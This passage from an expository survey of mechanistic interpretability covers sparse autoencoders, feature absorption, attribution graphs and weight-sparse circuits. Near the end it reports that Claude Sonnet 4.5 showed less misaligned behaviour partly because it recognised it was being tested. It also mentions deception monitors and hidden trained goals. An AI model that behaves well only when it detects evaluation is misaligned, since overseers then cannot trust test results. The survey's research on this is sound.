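With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4, so the guarantee holds even if someone adds, removes or replaces any four examples. However, each run uses only about a tenth of the data. Across image models and GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer components and were up to 56 per cent more accurate. In a circuit for African crocodiles, for example, the method kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds. The guarantee ensures that a circuit is stable, but the circuit can still be wrong. If every crocodile photograph showed a riverbank, the method could easily keep a neuron for riverbanks.

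### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Other researchers automated the older task of describing what a neuron responds to. *Network Dissection* had matched neurons to a fixed list of labels, and later methods such as MILAN generated descriptions in ordinary language. In 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* extended this to language models. The OpenAI group that wrote it included Nick Cammarata, who had sorted 800 image patches by hand in earlier work.

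In their method, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score was based on how well the predicted and real activations correlated.

For example, suppose the explanation is "words about cars", and the predicted activations on four words are 0, 10, 0 and 0. If the real activations are 0, 8, 0 and 2, the correlation is 0.97. If the neuron also responds to cats and the fourth word is "cat", the real activations might be 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the correlation falls to 0.73. The score can reveal a second meaning that a page of top examples would not show, provided that the test passages include it.

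The group applied this to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but most of the full set scored poorly. A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, that it made bad predictions from a good one, or that the neuron has no short description. The last is the most troubling because a better explainer would not fix it.

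Explaining a fixed set of examples still leaves out the experiments that researchers used to separate rival hypotheses, such as drawing curves to rule out clocks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, a system in which a vision-language model plans such experiments itself. It can retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate or edit others, record the responses and revise its hypothesis. Between them, these methods now cover much of the manual routine:

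| Manual step | Automatic version |
|---|---|
| Describe what a neuron's strongest examples share | MILAN, GPT-4 explanations |
| Check the description on new inputs | simulation score |
| Design stimuli to separate two hypotheses | MAIA |
| Find the components and connections that matter | ACDC, attribution patching |
| Check that the result does not depend on a few examples | Certified Circuits |

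Working out what each part of a circuit does is the hardest step to automate, and it is also hard to tell whether an agent has succeeded. An agent can be tested on a circuit that people already understand, but its language model may have read the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 description of the name circuit that lists the main classes of head and refers to published work and tutorials. The description credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the score of "John" directly, but the experiments showed that they redirect the name movers' attention. A reader who knew only that the answer named the right kinds of head could easily mistake it for a successful analysis.

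## Neurons with several meanings, and the move to learned features

GPT-4's explanations of most GPT-2 XL neurons scored poorly, perhaps partly because many of those neurons have no short description. Researchers studying image models had reported such neurons from the start. Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, for which *Feature Visualization* had produced images of cats, foxes and cars, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. They called a neuron that responds to unrelated things like these polysemantic. A neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either way is not polysemantic, because it responds to only one kind of thing.

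Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because one weight can stand for many possible connections (25 if both neurons have five meanings). Suppose the cat-and-car neuron has a weight of 2 to a later neuron that responds to both kittens and taxis. The weight might connect cats to kittens, cars to taxis, or both, and we can't tell which from its value alone.

### A car feature spread over dog detectors

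The car circuit suggests where such neurons come from. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in mixed4c, the one built from wheel and window neurons. The next layer has none, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This mixing is hard to explain as a failure to separate cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them in mixed4c. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks.

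A later layer can still recover the car if cars and dogs rarely appear together. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature switches on two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can store six features. If a car switches on neurons 1 and 4, a car neuron in the next layer can compute max(0, n₁ + n₄ − 1). It outputs 1 for a car and 0 for any other single feature, because no other feature switches on both neurons. But if a snout switches on neurons 1 and 2 and a floppy ear switches on neurons 3 and 4, a dog that has both features switches on all four neurons, and the car neuron fires.

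### Five features in two dimensions

One circuit is thin evidence for a general explanation, and nobody could list the features that InceptionV1 "really" has. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore built small networks in which they chose the features themselves. Each network squeezes a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

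h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I:

loss = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and two dimensions, sparsity determined how many features the network stored and how it arranged them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

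In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° is about 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are about 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero. The two values of 0.31 are interference that makes features 2 and 5 look slightly active.

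A rough calculation shows why the ReLU matters. Take the five cases in which one feature is fully active, and treat all features as equally important. Dropping a feature gives an error of 1, so storing only two features gives a total error of 3. Without the ReLU, the pentagon does worse, with an error of 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 1.5, per case and 7.5 in total. The ReLU removes the 0.81 terms, which reduces the total to just under 1.

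The network can remove the remaining interference with a negative bias if it also lengthens the directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes out exactly right, but combinations do not:

| Features active | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
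| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both active features disappear and an inactive one appears instead. (A single feature at half strength also comes out too low, at 0.28, so a smaller bias is a better compromise in practice.) Whether such errors matter depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active together in about 2 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each is active half the time. Hinton and colleagues had found the same condition in 1986, when their overlapping zones could encode a few dots at once but not many.

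The toy networks also tended to store two features in opposite directions if they never occurred together, and at right angles if they always did. This fits a car feature that shares neurons with dog detectors better than it would fit one that shared neurons with wheel detectors. In a layer whose individual neurons matter, some neurons must be polysemantic if the layer stores more features than it has neurons.

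These results show that training can produce superposition, which earlier researchers had only suspected, but they don't show that superposition explains neuron 55. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results would generalise to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts two explanations for polysemantic neurons. Scherlis and colleagues argued that a network with limited capacity does best to represent its less important features polysemantically. Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemanticity can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity, even when the network has enough neurons for every feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds a method called PURE, whose results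 suggest that much polysemanticity comes from circuits that overlap in the same neuron. If so, a researcher might separate neuron 55's responses to cats and cars by separating the circuits that feed it.

Another explanation came from a failed attempt to prevent superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe models that they trained to have very sparse activity, in some cases with only one active neuron at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had several meanings. Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token:

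- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among the other three. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. This case is worse for an interpreter than the pentagon, where a well-chosen direction can usually separate the features. Here the neuron gives the same output for A and B, so no analysis of its activation can recover which one was present.

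### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that outnumber the neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool, and Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x, converts them into a longer list of feature activations f, and uses that list to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

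x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero. Each column of W_d gives the direction of one learned feature. The column's length is normally fixed at 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations.

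Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.6 and 0.8. The autoencoder could represent them with one feature per neuron, active at 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. It could instead use a single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), active at 1, for a penalty of λ. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so the single feature gives a lower total loss. If that combination of activations recurs often in the data, training favours learning a feature for it.

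Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and mostly studied the one with 4,096 features.

One of the learned features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic in this way. A search of the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron found only one piece of Arabic, and the feature's direction gives weights of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model uses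 it. The autoencoder never had access to the model's output, so it could easily have learned patterns in the data that the model did not use.

### Learned features compared with neurons

The Arabic feature was an easy case that the researchers had picked, so they also compared features with neurons in general:

| Test | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median interpretability score from a person who did not know which was which | 12 | 0 |
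| Predicting from an explanation which tokens the unit makes likelier (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the best match in a second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", and 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. He scored examples from the whole range of activations, as the curve researchers had. He was one of the paper's authors, so the automated test is a helpful check, although the gap between features and neurons is much smaller on that test. The last comparison is a little unfair to neurons, because each feature had 4,096 candidates to match in the other model while each neuron had only 512, and having more candidates raises the best match by chance.

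Even with those reservations, the features were clearly easier to interpret than the neurons, though it is less certain how much of the layer they explain. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, but that figure includes the contribution of features that nobody could interpret.

The features also depended on how many the autoencoder could learn. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, and the researchers called this feature splitting. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third was puzzling until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. They had not been looking for this distinction, which makes the third feature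 one of the best arguments for the method.

### The missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders also allowed a direct test of the 2020 image work. The ten curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps that "double curve" neurons only partly fill. If superposition was hiding the remaining curve detectors, an autoencoder should find them. Liv Gorton tested this in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training autoencoders on the network's first five layers with 5 billion sets of activations from ImageNet photographs.

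Gorton then drew curves at many orientations and radii, as the original researchers had, and recorded how the learned features responded. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves that no neuron responded to. So the early researchers had described their neurons correctly, but by cataloguing only neurons they had missed part of what the layer represents.

One double curve neuron, number 359, split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two curves and a leftover double curve detector. Gorton suspected the leftover was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single curve features strengthened. This fits the superposition account, but the experimenter chooses the penalty, and a setting that gives a tidier result may not give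 the correct one.

The method also helped with neurons that the original catalogue's compilers had been unable to categorise. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, for example, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. The method split a boundary detector in mixed3b that preferred fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur.

Gorton called the study a very early report and presented chosen examples, without measuring how many neurons the method clarifies. The study tested what activates the new curve features, but didn't include the evidence from weights and later neurons that had made the original curve work so convincing. The autoencoder for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton later found that many features spread across branches, so the study probably missed some. Curve detectors were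 among the least affected, with up to about 80 per cent of a feature's positive weight in the branch the study had used. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, also found examples of features spread across layers, and concluded that explaining the network as a whole would need automated interpretation.

### Features that change between training runs

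Filling the gaps is less impressive because autoencoders don't all fill them in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the directions for reading the activations and the directions for rebuilding them both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

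Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so a sensible description of a feature doesn't show that another autoencoder will learn it too. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which Bricken and colleagues and Gorton used, learned more consistent features than the newer TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and that researchers should not treat them as the definitive list of the features a model uses.

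Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features mattered little individually. Removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

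The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. This can happen even when no individual features match. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The second set is also at right angles and describes the same space equally well, but none of its features has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the first, so the two runs have no matching features at a threshold of 0.7.

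Something similar could affect curve detectors. If the layer represents orientation as a continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues' later analysis suggests, there may be no single correct way to divide the loop into separate detectors. The neurons in the original family would still leave real gaps in coverage, but the exact orientations of the new detectors might mean little.

Gerasimov and colleagues also collected the features that recurred across runs and used them to initialize a new autoencoder, which reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This is a practical remedy for instability, though a feature can also recur because of a consistent error in the method.

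### Features that absorb one another

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a mistake of that kind. A feature in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect words starting with "s". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had absorbed the general feature's role for that word. Ablating it made the model much worse at giving the word's first letter, but ablation no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of the feature's direction that represented "starts with s".

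The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Describing the word with both features, each with an activation of 1, gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can produce the same sum with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature occurs only alongside another, and they found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

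Absorption is a more serious problem than splitting. If a feature for the letter "l" splits into one for capitals and one for small letters, a researcher can find both and combine them. But a feature that has stopped responding to a few of the words it should cover still looks fine on a page of examples. Someone using such a feature to monitor a model for deception could not assume the model was honest whenever the feature was inactive.

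### Random baselines and known features

Researchers have no correct list of a real model's features to check against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the kind that Paulo and Belrose found less consistent, did best, recovering 43 per cent of the features, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common.

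Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of the autoencoders random. These scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The results cast more doubt on the tests than on the features, because one of the baselines let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left considerable room for learning.

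### Known and unknown concepts

A simpler test of the method is whether it helps with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 tasks in which a classifier had to infer something from a language model's activations, such as whether a named athlete played basketball. They expected learned features to help most when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training ones. On average, adding classifiers based on autoencoders did not improve on ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, in any of these conditions.

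*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study by Wu and colleagues. In that study, simple baselines were also better than sparse autoencoders at detecting 500 concepts, and prompting or further training was better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept that somebody has already named. An autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier trained directly on the activations predictably does better. But logistic regression cannot find a concept that nobody has labeled. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering such concepts, for example what predicts whether people will click on a headline.

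This seems to be the strongest argument for the method, and the features for base64-encoded text and for curves in the gaps both support it. A discovered feature only needs to be a good candidate, because researchers can then test it with drawn stimuli, ablations or an ordinary classifier. The argument is weaker for a safety audit that has to establish that a model does not represent a concept, because an autoencoder that misses rare features, or merges them with others, can leave out a concept the model does represent.

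## Circuits of learned features, and the aim of complete understanding

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features but doesn't show how a model computes one feature from others. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wanted both the features and the weighted connections between them. From 2024, several groups tried to diagram both for language models, mostly with learned features in place of neurons.

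### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then treated the learned features as parts of the model:

activations = sum of (feature activation × feature direction) + constant + error

The error term is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Including it makes the equation exact, so researchers can patch a feature as they would patch a neuron or an attention head.

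Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each feature. To reduce the errors of attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the original and patched values. For a ReLU neuron whose input falls from 3 to −2, the gradient is 1 for three-fifths of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is about 0.6. The estimate is then −5 × 0.6 = −3, which is the actual change in the neuron's output. They kept the features with large estimated effects, then selected the connections between them in a similar way.

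On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favors the features, because each error term counts as one item even though it is a whole list of numbers. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

One circuit handles sentences that begin, for example, "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number past it, and others promote singular or plural verbs. Marks and colleagues had raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label, but the resulting 86 nodes accounted for only 21 per cent of the behaviour.

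They also used features to repair a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's profession only 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent, or 93.1 per cent with retraining, and the match with gender fell almost to chance. Unlike most other methods, the repair needed no examples that separated gender from profession.

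### How an attribution graph works

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computes them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead used transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP neurons with these features produces a "replacement model".

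The replacement is rough. For an 18-layer test model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study. They add the errors back as constants and hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original model, along with the numbers used to rescale the residual stream. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's total input is a plain sum of contributions, called edges:

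edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight depends on how well the direction s writes to the residual stream matches the direction t reads. If s writes (0.6, 0.8) and t reads with weights (2, 1), the weight between them is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If s has an activation of 2, the edge is 2 × 2 = 4. If a second feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to t is 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5. When s and t are at different positions in the text, the weight also includes the routes through attention heads.

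The full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

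The graph shows "Dallas" features exciting "Texas" features, and "capital" features exciting a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Another route skips the intermediate step.

To check the graph, the researchers changed the features' activity in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

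Some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the method holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer and direct effects before that layer therefore have to match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues gave the most weight to changes in the model's output.

They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples came from these successes. The figure rests on their own judgement of what was satisfying. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

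### What the graphs leave out

The method holds attention fixed, so a graph can show what a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. For an induction head continuing "red cat sat red", the graph could show information moving from "cat" to the final position, but it would omit the matching step that picked out "cat". Kamath and colleagues later made progress on this problem.

Each graph also describes a single prompt, whereas a weight in InceptionV1 is the same for every image. Ameisen and colleagues looked for weights between features that would hold across prompts, but found that many large ones connected features that were never active together. They adjusted for this:

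adjusted weight = weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation)

The adjustment changes a weight of 5 to 0 if the two features are never active together. It changes a weight of 0.5 to 2 if the source's activation is always 4 when the target is active. But it handles inhibition badly. In the toy car neuron, the fur input keeps the neuron silent, so the two might never be active together and the adjusted weight would be 0, even though the connection matters.

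In a joint report that opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations reproduced many of the original findings in smaller open models. They also found that transcoders can split a geometric structure into separate pieces. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum, with features that act like entries in a lookup table. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the modular addition network does. Each graph may correctly trace one sum without showing the general method. In many other graphs, error terms were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

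*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies another problem, using a toy network whose computation was known. Because its features can write directly to later layers, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same result. In the Dallas example, this could make "Dallas" appear to promote "Austin" directly even if the model always went through Texas. The direct path is therefore less certain, but the problem doesn't undermine the evidence for the Texas step.

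### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

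They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

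1. One neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the text, where a positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. A person can examine them all, as researchers could with the connections in the networks of the 1980s.

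Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this mistake and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests the explanation was useful beyond the unusual network it came from.

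Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day.

As a possible way around this problem, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

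In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results on language tasks such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, but argued that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's real computation. This could happen because the search selects circuits that are small and do the task well, whether or not they do it the way the full model does. If a model uses a complicated method but also contains a simpler one that normally contributes little, the search could return the simpler one. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their test was imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

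*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method for explaining single weights over the model's whole range of training text, rather than on a chosen task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had such explanations, far more than in dense ones. This approach is closer to what the Circuits researchers did with InceptionV1, where a connection had to make sense for photographs in general.

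### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether researchers needed learned features or special training. They argued that earlier comparisons had measured the wrong thing. Marks and colleagues, for example, used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a model's activations, including the coordinates of an MLP layer's output.

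An MLP neuron's activation is one number, but the layer multiplies it by a separate weight for each of thousands of output coordinates. A circuit that uses only one neuron can therefore seem to involve thousands of units if a researcher counts the coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits measured at the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits measured at the MLP outputs.

Arora and colleagues also used a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. It treats nonlinear steps as multiplication by a fixed number, so one backward pass through the model can divide the output among the neurons. With this method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on the subject-verb tasks, about as good as circuits of autoencoder features, with no autoencoder to train or reconstruction error to explain.

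They then repeated the Dallas experiment in a version of Llama. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing one neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

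A different model and different units gave a strikingly similar picture. However, the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out more than nine-tenths of the selected neurons. The groups are also clearer than the individual neurons in them, since one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say that ADAG, their automated successor from 2026, does much to solve this problem.

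A small set of neurons can control one task even if each of them also does several things in other contexts, so these results don't show that neurons in language models usually have one meaning.

### How close anyone has come to understanding a whole network

In his 2020 talk, Olah suggested InceptionV1 as the obvious network to understand fully. He thought succeeding once, even with immense effort, would profoundly change how people talked about neural networks. At the time, his group understood less than a third of the network's neurons well, and nobody has since published a complete account of it.

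The best candidates for complete understanding are much smaller networks. The 1986 symmetry network is completely understood by almost any definition, but Olah wanted a non-trivial network. Nanda and colleagues came close with a network trained on modular addition, although they described what the neurons computed without fully deriving it from the weights. Explanations of language models cover selected behaviours or some of the weights. Barez and colleagues wrote in a late 2026 survey of the field that people still build increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding how they work.

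Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding should remain the aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from a team led by Neel Nanda, explains why the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team had been disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Autoencoders still had large errors, models compensated when researchers removed components, and the most important behaviours now involved long chains of reasoning and tool use. The team recommends choosing a task that measures useful progress and trying the simplest methods first.

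Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to zero, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It worked at least as well as autoencoder features, though the researchers knew little about the mechanism behind it.

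This is a good argument that partial knowledge can be useful. But Google DeepMind also notes that it is hard to tell whether such a change removed the model's awareness of the test or had some other effect. A better understanding of the mechanism would help settle that and make the 8 per cent figure easier to trust.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues for continuing to pursue complete understanding because mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. The bracket circuit supports this, since examining its weights revealed a weakness that ordinary testing could easily have missed. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for circuits that also occur in larger dense models. They could also study one important behaviour, such as deception, through a sparse model bridged to a dense one.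 They admit that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

The two positions overlap. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach will work, and it accepts tests of understanding as useful tasks. In one such test, researchers tried to discover a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. The two sides disagree mainly about how much effort to put into work whose practical value may take years to appear. On the evidence so far, it seems reasonable for some groups to keep pursuing complete understanding, but hard to justify making AI safety depend on it.

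### What a few chosen examples can prove

Both sides need good evidence that their explanations are right. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relied too much on intuition. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand a neuron, whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers who choose examples by eye may also pick those that fit what they already believe.

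They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how misleading an optimised image can be. The example is a neuron that detects random noise and activates more strongly the more probable an image is under a bell-curve distribution for each pixel. The most probable image is plain grey, because every pixel is at its average value. But an image of 10,000 random pixels is typically about 100 standard deviations away from plain grey, so the optimised image would look nothing like the static that the neuron responds to in practice.

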